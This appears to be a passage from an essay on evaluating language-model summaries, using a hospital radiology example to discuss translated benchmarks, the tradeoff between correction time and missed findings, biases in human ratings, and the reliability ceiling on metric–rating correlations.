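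That prediction needs a test, and Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) show how to run one in *Gold vs. Translation*. They asked whether a machine-translated version of MMLU, a large knowledge test in English, could stand in for tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Over 29 models, tau-b between the translated and native tests ranged from 0.89, where the subject matter was similar, to 0.51 for facts about Sweden. They then checked whether the translated score still helped to predict the native one after accounting for model size and language skill. It clearly helped in four of seven comparisons, the results were marginal in two, and it gave no significant help with the Swedish facts. The hospital could check in the same way whether ROUGE-L predicts correction time after accounting for summary length.

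No measurement can determine how much each outcome is worth. Suppose the tuned model saves two minutes per summary but misses three more pneumonias per 1,000 reports. For every 1,000 reports, the department must weigh about 33 hours of radiologists' time against three more missed pneumonias. Averaging ROUGE-L and accuracy would hide that judgment in the weights. Jacobs and Wallach similarly want people to argue openly about the values behind definitions of fairness, not leave them inside the mathematics.

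### When the human ratings are wrong

Evaluators usually check automatic scores against human ratings, but these ratings are imperfect too. The experts in Xiao and colleagues' study seem to have treated two qualities as one, and style can sway readers. Dai and colleagues add that in most studies of news summaries, "expert" means someone with experience in summarisation or language technology, not someone who uses the summaries. For the hospital, the right raters may include the ward doctors who act on the reports.

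Evaluators can allow for random disagreement. It sets a ceiling on the correlation between any metric X and the ratings Y:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho_X\, \rho_Y}$$

where ρ is reliability, the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between models. If ROUGE-L has a reliability of 0.95 and one radiologist's ratings have 0.60, the ceiling is 0.75, so an observed correlation of 0.60 is better than it looks. Averaging three such radiologists raises the reliability of the ratings to 0.82 and the ceiling to 0.88.

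Adding raters doesn't correct a bias they all share. If every reader favours a confident tone, a metric that rewards that tone will correlate well with their ratings, and both will be wrong in the same way. Using evidence with different weaknesses helps protect against this. Some cases have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the summary, such as a later CT scan, and the hospital can use those cases to check its radiologists as well as its models.
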